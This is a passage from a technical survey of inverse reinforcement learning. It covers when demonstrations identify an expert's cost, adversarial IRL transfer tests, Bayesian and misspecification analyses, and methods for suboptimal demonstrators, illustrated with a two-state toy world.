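$$V(A) = 2 + \tfrac12\left(0.8\,V(A) + 0.2\cdot(-2)\right).$$

The solution is now 3. Staying in A still costs 2, so the two costs recommend opposite actions.

The shaped cost adds 1 to every attempt to enter B, even when the door doesn't open. With the new transition probabilities, correct shaping would add only 0.2, so the cost of each attempt is 0.8 too high. Multiplying this excess by the discounted number of attempts, 5/3, gives the difference of 4/3. An agent with the original cost keeps trying if the chance of success is above zero, while one with the shaped cost gives up if the chance is below one half.

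A cost can therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour in one environment but fail to guide behaviour well in another. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating data as sufficient for a purpose if any two costs that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. By this test, a soft-optimal expert's policy is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but not for finding one when the door sticks.

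Economists often need the stronger kind of knowledge. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, we have to know investors' preferences, because their existing trading policy only describes what they do without the tax.

Letting the cost depend on the state the agent actually reaches might seem to solve the problem. If shaping adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the cost, where s′ is the actual next state, the terms cancel under any transition probabilities. In the shaped example, a successful attempt would cost 2 and a failed one 1, and the total for trying would again be 5/3.

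However, we can't learn the cost of a failed attempt from an environment in which attempts never fail. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every state and action whose transition probabilities change. A cost that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value for that state and action in the new environment, because two different probability distributions over next states are never multiples of each other. We can therefore change the costs of the next states to give the new average any value while preserving the old one. This result applies only to costs that depend on the next state. If costs depend only on the state and action, the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping.

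### A known cost for one action in each state

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing one cost in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, as Kang describes it, the model specifies the cost of replacing an engine, and the data determine the rest. Call the action with the known cost the anchor action, a_s. Putting it into the general formula and rearranging gives

$$V(s) = c(s,a_s) + \log\pi_E(a_s|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

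Everything on the right is known except V. The equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Once we have V, the general formula gives the cost of every other action. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar.

The soft-optimal agent for (1, 1, 0, 1) stays in A with probability 0.414 and in B with probability 0.794. If we know that staying costs 1 in A and 0 in B, the equation gives V(A) = 2(1 + log 0.414) = 0.235 and V(B) = 2 log 0.794 = −0.462. The formula then returns the correct cost of 1 for each move.

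In practice, modellers often don't know the anchor cost and set it to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences over actions the model can represent. That is right for the environment that produced the data, but a wrong anchor cost can still affect predictions for other environments. If we set both staying costs to zero for the same agent, we get (0, −1, 0, 2), which is another shaped version of the true cost. If the door is then locked, so that trying to leave A always fails, trying forever and staying both cost 2 under the true cost. Under (0, −1, 0, 2), staying costs 0 and trying forever costs −2, so an agent minimising this cost would never stop trying to leave.

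### Costs that depend only on the state

Another way to rule out shaped costs is to assume that the cost depends only on the state. A shaped version of a state-only cost is usually not state-only itself, because the expected Φ of the next state depends on the action. So the data determine a state-only cost up to a constant exactly when the only functions Φ for which

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

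is the same for every action in each state are the constant ones. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a check on the transition matrices. Subtract the matrix for each of the other actions from the matrix for one chosen action, and stack the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

The two-state world passes this test because in each state the agent can choose where to be next. If being in A costs x more than being in B, the log-odds of ending up in B are x/2 from either state. The noisy expert heads for B nine times in ten from both states, so x = 2 log 9, or about 4.39. Without any restriction on the cost, we could not even have said that the expert preferred B.

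We can also sometimes detect that the state-only assumption is false. The soft-optimal agent for (1, 1, 0, 1) slips about twice as often in A as in B, but no state-only cost produces unequal slip rates in this world. In larger problems, a state-only cost may fit well enough that we don't notice the assumption is false.

When transitions are random, being able to reach many states isn't enough to identify the cost. Suppose there are three rooms, and from any of them one action leads to the middle room while the other leads to the left or right room with equal probability. Subtracting 1 from the cost of being in the left room and adding 1 to the cost of being in the right room leaves the expected cost of every step after the first unchanged, whatever the agent does. The differences in expected cost between policies therefore stay the same, and the agent's behavior can't show whether it prefers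 the left room to the right.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave conditions for telling costs apart, which Cao and colleagues generalise. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the environment must not force it around a cycle of fixed length. Suppose, for example, that every action moves the agent between a daytime state and a night-time state. Adding 1 to the cost of every night-time state then changes every policy's total by the same amount, so behaviour can't reveal whether night-time states cost the agent more.

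### Adversarial IRL and its transfer tests

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the separation of cost from shaping into a practical algorithm. The classifier in adversarial IRL contains two learned functions, an estimated cost ĉ and a shaping term h. In a deterministic environment, when the learner matches the expert perfectly and the classifier is as good as possible, these satisfy

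$$-\log\pi_E(a|s) = \hat c(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The true state-only cost c and its soft value function V satisfy the same equation as the learned ĉ and h. Subtracting the two equations shows that h(s′) − V(s′) is the same for every next state s′ reachable from s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, h − V is constant across them, so the learned cost ĉ differs from c only by a constant.

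Fu and colleagues tested this on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the agent received a reward only for acting in one state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, but when it could also depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped reward. After they changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

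Two further tests used simulated movement. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right after the reward was learned. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then two of its legs were disabled and shrunk. The table gives average total rewards over five runs in the changed environments. The trajectory classifier is a version of the one Finn and colleagues proposed.

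| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory classifier | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory classifier | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, reused | No reward reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

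In the maze, the learned state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. With the same reward, the disabled ant learned to crawl forward on its two remaining legs, which no other learned reward or policy achieved. Its score was still less than half of the score with the true reward. The trajectory classifier failed with either kind of reward, and Fu and colleagues found that it performed poorly even in the original tasks. A state-only reward therefore helps only if the learner can fit the expert.

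Restricting the reward to depend only on state made imitation worse in one of the original environments. On HalfCheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. The standard reward for this task includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward can't represent directly. Someone who wants a transferable cost may therefore have to accept worse imitation.

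Kang removes the theorem's conditions one at a time and shows that each is needed. If the learned cost can depend on the action, every shaped version fits again. If some states aren't linked, the learned cost can be off by a different constant in each group of linked states. If training stops before the learner matches the expert, the equation doesn't hold.

Random transitions cause two problems. The first is that the right-hand side of the equation contains the next state, which varies, while −log π_E(a|s) does not, so the classifier may be unable to fit −log π_E(a|s) exactly. Kang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) addressed this by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. The second problem remains even with that change. In the three-room world, every pair of rooms is linked, but the costs of the left and right rooms still can't be told apart. This example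 contradicts a theorem of Fu and colleagues, which treats linked states as sufficient without requiring deterministic transitions.

They also claim the converse, that a reward which gives the right behaviour under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. This is true for rewards that depend on the state and action, but not for rewards that can also depend on the next state, because shaping with the actual next state cancels out in every environment.

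### Watching the expert in more than one environment

We can also tell costs apart by changing the environment and observing the expert again. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the scale of an exactly optimal agent's cost, from ambiguity that remains because we have observed the expert in too few environments. If we can choose the transition probabilities, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

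The sticking door shows how so few experiments can be enough. Suppose we know that staying costs 1 in A and 0 in B, that leaving B is never worthwhile, and that the cost m of trying to leave A is between 1 and 2. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, trying until it works costs 2m/(1 + p), so an exactly optimal expert tries when m is less than 1 + p. If we set p to 1/2, we can see from whether the expert tries which half of the range contains m. Each further experiment halves the remaining range, and ten experiments determine m to within 0.001.

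A soft-optimal expert reveals more in each environment. Its policy in one environment gives a family of costs related by shaping, and its policy in another gives a second family. The true cost belongs to both, and Cao and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough, the costs the families share differ only by a constant. Rolland and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for this. The matrix with one block row [I − γ₁P¹_a, I − γ₂P²_a] for each action a must have rank 2|S| − 1, where 1 and 2 index the environments.

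In the two-state world, making the door stick is enough. Staying has the same effect in both environments, so any shaping function that accounts for both experts must take the same values in both. Since the sticking door changes the effect of moving out of A, Φ(A) must then equal Φ(B). With the normal door, soft-optimal agents for the original cost (1, 1, 0, 1) and the shaped cost (1, 2, −1, −1) both leave A 59% of the time. With the sticking door, they try to leave 52% and 34% of the time, respectively.

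The two experts can also share an environment and have different discount factors, because shaping that cancels at one discount factor generally doesn't cancel at another. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works under exactly the same rank condition as assuming a state-only cost. It therefore fails in the three-room world, however different the discount factors are.

We also have to know the experts' discount factors to identify the reward. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a reward can be unique for the assumed discount factors and still be wrong because those factors are wrong.

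All these results assume that the cost stays the same when the environment or the discount factor changes. This is easy to arrange with a simulated agent, but human data from two environments often come from two different groups, and a difference in their preferences could look like information about a shared cost. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, which makes the rank condition difficult to use in practice. They derive a separate condition for estimated matrices.

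### What no number of experts reveals

Some parts of a cost can't be identified in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with exogenous variables, which change over time unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. Weather is one example, and stock prices often are too. Suppose the cost is 5 higher whenever it rains. The agent can't affect the rain, so this adds the same amount to every policy's total cost. Watching the agent in a wetter climate doesn't reveal this extra cost, because the agent can't affect the rain there either.

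This ambiguity is also harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather, though it would matter if we used the learned cost to advise the agent on where to live. So we often don't need the whole cost. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any cost that fits two experts also produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise aims to generalise to new tasks, and contrasts this with earlier work that used data from several environments only to imitate behaviour in those environments.

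A single expert can be enough if the cost is restricted to a few known features. Suppose the cost is w₁ for each step spent in A plus w₂ for each move, so that the four costs are (w₁, w₁ + w₂, 0, w₂). No shaped version of such a cost has the same form, and neither does a version with a constant added, because staying in B must cost zero. The noisy expert's policy therefore determines both weights, with w₁ = 4.39 and w₂ = 0. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that two experts determine the cost exactly, not just up to a constant, if the rank condition holds and the features can't represent a constant.

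### Comparing pieces of behaviour

Asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer can also tell costs apart. Skalse and colleagues analyse a model in which a person compares short trajectory fragments and chooses by softmax over their total rewards. With unlimited comparisons, these choices determine the reward of every possible transition, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. For example, suppose the person compares staying in A for one step with moving out of it. Under (1, 1, 0, 1) both cost 1, so the person is equally likely to choose either. Under (1, 2, −1, −1) moving costs more, and the person chooses staying 73% of the time.

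As with demonstrations, much of the information comes from noise in people's choices. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the fragments, which can leave more of the reward undetermined. The method also assumes that people judge a fragment only by the costs within it. Someone who also considered that moving leaves the agent in a better place would be comparing Q values, and demonstrations already reveal those differences.

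### When another player is part of the environment

In a game, one player's environment includes the other player's policy, so an expert's responses to a fixed opponent are like data from a single environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with a softmax of its average rewards. Their example is a ranger planning patrols against a poacher.

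Suppose a ranger spends half the time in the north of a park and half in the south. One poacher gets a reward of 1 for avoiding the ranger and 0 otherwise. Another doesn't care about the ranger and always gets 1/2. Both expect 1/2 wherever they go, so each chooses north half the time, and no amount of data collected under this patrol can distinguish them. If the ranger moved permanently to the north, the first poacher would go south 73% of the time, while the second would still go south half the time.

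Recovering the reward exactly from one fixed leader policy requires a matrix of feature differences to have rank d, the number of unknown reward weights. This is impossible if the follower has d or fewer actions. Bergerault and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker standard called strategic identifiability, which requires only that a leader who plans with the learned reward does nearly as well as one who knows the true reward. They prove that learning from a fixed leader policy can fail to meet even this standard with unlimited data.

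Their solution has the leader choose policies whose responses will be informative. After K interactions, the leader's shortfall is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that on some games no method can do better than the order of √(d/K). The dependence on K is therefore the best possible, though the two bounds differ by a factor of √d. The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the follower chooses by softmax with a known noise level.

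## When demonstrations are few or the expert is imperfect

The results about which costs remain indistinguishable assume that we know exactly both the expert's policy and the rule by which its cost leads to its behaviour. In practice we have a limited number of recordings of someone who may not follow any of the usual rules. More recordings help us estimate the policy but not identify the rule.

### Averages in place of expectations

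When we have only recordings of the expert, we estimate the expert's expected cost by averaging the cost over those recordings. This estimate is reasonable for any one cost function if the recordings are complete. But we then search over all cost functions, and we can mistake sampling error for one of the expert's preferences.

In the example where the door out of A opens only one time in five, an expert that keeps trying and then stays in B makes 5/3 discounted attempts on average and spends a discounted 1/3 of a step in B. If we record it once and the door opens at the first try, the record's occupancy is (0, 1, 1, 0), which has three times as much time in B as any policy can expect. Averaging over more records brings the estimate closer but hardly ever makes it feasible. A policy that always tries the door and never leaves B must make exactly 5/3 expected attempts, so almost any other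 average violates the flow constraint. With 100 records, the average time in B is typically off by about 0.04, and the unpenalised objective is still unbounded.

We can separate the luck from the choices. Adding up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions under the soft-optimal policy for c gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_c(a_t|s_t) = \Big[V(s_0)-\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big[V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]\Big].$$

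The first bracket is the record's contribution to the entropy objective G. The last sum measures how much worse the next states turned out than the agent could have expected, and it averages to zero only over unlimited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If transitions are deterministic, the last sum vanishes and both objectives lead to the same cost. If transitions are random, the likelihood has the advantage of not depending on whether the door opened, but it is no longer concave in general, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution. The sample version of G stays concave when the cost is linear in known features.

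When the recordings don't cover a state, the method has to assume something about what the expert does there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) treats every action in such a state as equally likely. In the paper's setting this assumption is temporary, because the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. With ordinary recordings it may never be replaced, and it adds a constraint that no data support. For example, an optimal expert would choose both actions in state B equally often only if they were equally good.

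*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* makes the opposite choice and suggests requiring a positive slack, or extra cost, for any action that no demonstrator took. The noisy expert never stays in A in the five-step record, and staying there is a mistake under (1, 1, 0, 1). The same requirement would wrongly penalise a good action that no demonstrator tried.

### How fast the error shrinks

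Earlier analyses of IRL had the excess loss falling as 1/√n for n demonstrations, with a factor that grew as the square of the task's length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for the entropy objective. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

$$(\hat w-w^*)^\top H\,(\hat w-w^*)\ \lesssim\ \frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². Here w* is the best fit with unlimited data and H is the curvature of the objective there. The effective dimension d_* equals the number of features, for an entropy weight of 1, if transitions are deterministic and some cost in the class fits the expert exactly. Otherwise it can be larger. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's shrinks at the same rate.

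The proof assumes independent demonstrations, a cost that is linear in known, bounded features, and curvature in every direction, so that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The number of demonstrations also has to exceed a threshold. The proof doesn't assume that the expert visits every state, or even that the expert is soft-optimal. But if no cost in the class fits the expert, w* is only the best approximation in that class, and the bound doesn't limit how far w* is from the expert's own cost.

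Because the bound weights errors by curvature, it can be small even when the errors in the cost are large. Suppose the cost depends only on the state, and being in A costs x more than being in B. From the noisy expert's slip rate of 10%, we found x = 4.39. If we estimate the slip rate from 100 recorded actions, the standard error of x is about 0.67. For a more careful expert with a slip rate of 1%, it is about 2.0, and more than a third of 100-action records contain no slips, which leaves no finite estimate. After weighting by curvature, the squared error is about 1/100 in both cases. The careful expert's cost is harder to measure because large changes in it barely alter the behaviour.

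A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, it is not known whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical. Copying the policy directly can also achieve a rate of d/n if the policy has a simple form with d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore suggest using IRL when the cost is simpler than the policy, and copying the policy when it is simpler than the cost.

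Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use one long recording of the expert instead of separate demonstrations. They assume the expert is soft-optimal and estimate its policy by penalised maximum likelihood. From the costs compatible with that policy, they choose one by least squares, weighting each action by how often the expert takes it. They bound the error in the policy and the resulting error in the cost. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, the bound has extra terms for approximating them and for the iterative solver. These cost bounds apply to the distance from the least-squares cost, which may differ from the expert's own cost by potential shaping.

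### Keeping many costs in view

Many costs fit the data, so we could report all of them. Metelli and colleagues (2021, 2023) and Lindner and colleagues (2022) estimate the whole set of costs under which the expert is optimal, and leave the choice among them for later. In Poiani and colleagues' description of the approach, we estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, then use the earlier slack formula to describe every cost that fits these estimates. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one, which is the largest distance from any cost in either set to the nearest cost in the other.

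Poiani and colleagues prove that an algorithm that gets this distance below ε with probability 1 − δ needs, on the hardest problems, at least on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+|S|\right)$$

queries, for rewards between 0 and 1. Each query picks a state and an action and returns a random next state and the expert's choice in that state. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 40 billion, before a constant that the theorem leaves out. And a perfect estimate would still contain the zero cost.

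Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each cost a probability instead of only including or excluding it. We choose a prior P(c) and update it with the recorded actions:

$$P(c\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(c)\prod_t \pi_c(a_t|s_t),\qquad \pi_c(a|s)\ \propto\ e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

This decision rule applies a softmax to the ordinary Q values, and β measures how careful the expert is.

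Suppose three candidate costs have equal prior probability: (1, 1, 0, 1), which makes B the better state; (0, 1, 1, 1), which makes A the better state; and the zero cost. With β = 1, the noisy expert's five-step record raises the probability of the first to 58%, lowers the second to 4% and leaves the zero cost at 38%. Ten times as many steps in the same proportions would raise the first to 98%. The five steps are therefore only weak evidence that the expert prefers one state to another, and a single best-fitting cost would not have shown this weakness.

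If we add the shaped cost (1, 2, −1, −1) to the list, it predicts exactly the same actions as (1, 1, 0, 1), so the demonstrations don't change the prior odds between the two. Knowing that they remain ambiguous is still useful, because the two costs lead to opposite actions when the door sticks. In a fixed environment, we can also use the whole posterior without choosing a single cost. Expected cost is linear in c, so the best policy under uncertainty is the one that is best for the posterior average of the costs.

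### When the decision rule is unknown

Bayesian IRL needs a decision rule to compute a likelihood. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if we also have to infer the rule.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and bias. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume we know the policy and the environment perfectly. We then have to find the reward function and planner that produced the policy.

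Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward. An agent trying to maximise the person's reward would therefore have to guess what that reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

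The natural response is that such planners are contrived and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since running the planner on the reward does so. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But some uninteresting pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In the two-state world, where the expert moves in A and stays in B, and in terms of costs, they are:

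- a planner that always returns this policy, with zero cost;
- a planner that minimises the immediate cost, with the cost (0, −1, −1, 0), which rewards whatever the expert does;
- a planner that maximises the immediate cost, with the cost (0, 1, 1, 0).

The second of these is much like the solution −log π_E, which restates the policy as a cost.

In any pair of cost and planner that fits, we can also reverse the sign of the cost and reverse the planner without changing the behaviour. For example, an expert that minimises its total under (1, 1, 0, 1) behaves exactly like one that maximises its total under (−1, −1, 0, −1). Reversing both takes only a short program, so the two pairs have similar complexity.

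Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, using qualitative arguments, that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the policy, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that ideas of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so choosing a pair requires information that the policy doesn't contain.

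Observing the expert in more environments doesn't solve the problem in principle, because we can treat the environment as part of the state. The expert's behaviour across all environments is then one larger policy, and the same constructions apply.

How much the argument proves depends on how many bits apart two pairs can be and still have "similar complexity", and that number depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which the operations they use are short, but there is no generally accepted definition of one. A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so if reversing the planner takes 20 extra bits, the prior favours the original by about a million to one. A simplicity prior could therefore still get the sign of the cost right, despite the theorem about reversed costs. It would still favour the planner that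 minimises immediate cost if the reasonable pair is thousands of bits longer, as it would be if it had to list human biases, but this depends on the conjecture.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People often agree when they infer each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, besides favoring simple explanations, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

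One way to handle an imperfect expert is to build known biases into the model of the expert's behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that replaces exponential discounting with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future, and other work that accounts for attitudes to risk. These models may be more accurate, but Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

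Another way is to learn the biases from data. One method is to fit the planner to people's behaviour on tasks where we already know what they want, then use it on tasks where we don't. Another starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour. The first assumes that biases carry over between tasks, and the second assumes that people are close to rational. We can't get either assumption from behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learned planners and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

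We can also use evidence other than demonstrations, such as comparisons or answers to direct questions. But answers are behaviour too, so interpreting them requires a model of how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. Such evidence can still help if we understand its errors better than we understand errors in planning.

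Letting the expert's care β differ between states is a small extension of the softmax rule, but it can remove most of what demonstrations reveal. The noisy expert slips 10% of the time in both states, so its log-odds of acting correctly are log 9, or 2.2. Under (1, 1, 0, 1) a mistake adds 1/2 to the cost in A and 3/2 in B, so the expert's behavior fits this cost exactly with β = 4.4 in A and β = 1.5 in B. With other values of β, it fits every other cost that makes the intended policy uniquely optimal just as well. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the same point about data from a single person and proposes pooling data from several people who share a goal. That wouldn't help in the two-state world, because each person's β values could be chosen separately to fit any of these costs.

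### A habit that looks like a preference

Assuming the wrong decision rule for the expert can give a wrong cost even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose an expert has a cost of 4 for each step in A and 2 for each move, so the four costs are (4, 6, 0, 2). Leaving A costs 6 in total and staying there forever costs 8, so the best policy is to leave. But this expert is short-sighted and applies a softmax to immediate costs alone. In either state, the immediate cost of moving is 2 higher than that of staying, so the expert stays with probability 0.88.

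Suppose we fit a soft-optimal policy to this behaviour, using the correct two features and unlimited data. The only weights that fit are a cost of 0 for each step in A and 2 for each move. The model predicts the probability of every action exactly, and we conclude that the expert doesn't mind being in A. An assistant that planned with this cost would leave the expert there, at a true cost of 8 instead of 6.

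More data would not reveal the error. Making the door stick would not reveal it either, because the expert and the fitted model would both still stay put 88% of the time. If we had known that the expert was short-sighted, we would have inferred the cost of moving but nothing about the cost of being in A, because both actions in A incur it. The wrong rule estimates the cost of being in A as exactly zero, even though the data don't constrain it.

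### Which wrong rules do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact test for whether such an error is harmless. Let f be the rule we assume the expert follows and g the rule it actually follows, where both map a cost to a policy. If the expert's true cost is c, we observe the policy g(c) and find some cost c′ with f(c′) = g(c). The error is harmless if every such c′ is equivalent to c for our purpose.

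They prove that this happens exactly when g(c) = f(t(c)) for some change of costs t that always preserves equivalence. In other words, the expert has to behave as the assumed rule would for a harmlessly altered cost. (The assumed rule must also give equivalent costs when it is correct.)

They consider two goals for the inferred cost, which are to have the same optimal policies as the true cost or to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two costs rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to the costs of particular next states that leave each action's average cost unchanged.

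We can apply the test to the softmax of ordinary Q values. If we assume the wrong β but the expert is equally careful everywhere, the inferred cost is a positive multiple of the true one, so the error is harmless for both purposes.

If the expert's care varies between states, the inferred cost still has the right optimal policies, but it may rank the others wrongly. If we assume β = 1 throughout for the noisy expert that was really minimising (1, 1, 0, 1) with uneven care, we would infer that a mistake adds 2.2 to the cost in either state. Under this inferred cost, always staying in A would be 4.4 worse than the intended policy and always moving would be only 1.5 worse, although they are equally bad under the true cost. This error may not matter for training an agent to act optimally in the same environment, but it would matter for choosing between two flawed policies.

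The short-sighted expert fails the test for both purposes. It behaves as a far-sighted expert would if A had no cost, and removing A's cost changes the optimal policy.

The test only separates harmless errors from harmful ones. In practice we would like to know whether a nearly correct rule gives a nearly correct cost, but it may not. Suppose an expert accidentally picks the wrong action once in a thousand times, however costly the mistake. In a state with two actions, a softmax fit with β = 1 gives the mistake an extra cost of log 999, or about 6.9, even if the true extra cost is 500. If the expert erred once in ten thousand times instead, each action's probability would change by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the fitted extra cost would rise by 2.3.

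In their 2024 overview, Skalse and Abate report similar concerns from other work. Chan and colleagues (2021) found empirically that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that being wrong about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

### Bounding the expert's shortfall

We can assume a limit on the total cost of an expert's mistakes instead of modelling how the expert makes them. The expert's shortfall under a cost function c is its expected cost minus the lowest possible expected cost. This difference is the negative of the separation objective F(c). We keep every cost function under which the shortfall stays within the limit.

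Poiani and colleagues assume that we observe one optimal expert and several others whose costs exceed the optimum by at most a known amount from every starting state. Each extra expert adds linear constraints on the slacks. In the two-state world, suppose a second expert always stays in A, and we know that this costs at most 1 more than the optimal policy. This expert has an occupancy of 2 in A, so the slack of staying there is at most 1/2. With the optimal expert alone, we knew only that this slack wasn't negative.

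Extra experts are most informative when they behave very differently from the optimal one but do nearly as well, and they add nothing when they behave identically. The constraints they provide only limit how bad an alternative can be, so they can rule out exaggerated costs but never the zero cost. These constraints also require more data if an extra expert takes some of its actions only rarely. When the extra experts' shortfalls are small relative to the lowest probability they give to any action they take, querying every state and action equally often is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

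"Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator" requires a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, rather than an optimal expert. The costs that satisfy all the limits can still identify the best policy in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. In the second, no demonstrator is close to optimal, but their behaviour is varied enough that any seriously wrong cost would put at least one of them over its limit.

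Because constant costs satisfy every limit, the method then chooses the cost under which the demonstrators do best compared with a policy known to be poor. Suppose we have only the noisy expert, with a declared limit of 0.19, its true shortfall under (1, 1, 0, 1). If costs must lie between −1 and 1 and the poor policy chooses at random, one solution is (1, −0.73, −0.73, −0.73). This cost penalises only staying in A, so always moving is as good as going to B and remaining there. The expert's shortfall also equals the limit under the true cost, but the random policy makes its mistakes mainly in A, so costs that penalise those mistakes do better in the comparison.

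In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy's shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, which assumed the same noise level for every demonstrator, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

A second test trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic tasks. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made wrong calls to the other four. The correct solution received a higher learned score than one with at most one error in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. This method gives high scores to whatever is common in the data, and when all five demonstrators are included,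 four of them misuse any given tool.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because it received information about the demonstrators' quality in the form of limits. In racing, one of Poiani and colleagues' examples, lap times might supply such limits without showing which parts of the driving produced them. In many other settings nobody knows the shortfall, since it depends on the cost we are trying to find. The 2026 paper suggests treating the limits as settings to tune, starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. A limit that is too tight excludes the true cost. At a fixed scale, a declared limit of 0.1 for the noisy expert would rule out (1, 1, 0, 1).

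A limit on the shortfall also excludes some of Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives. Under the reversed cost (−1, −1, 0, −1), the expert that goes to B and stays there does worse than any other policy and falls 1 short of the best. Any limit below 1 excludes that cost at this scale, but the limit can't be inferred from the expert's behaviour.
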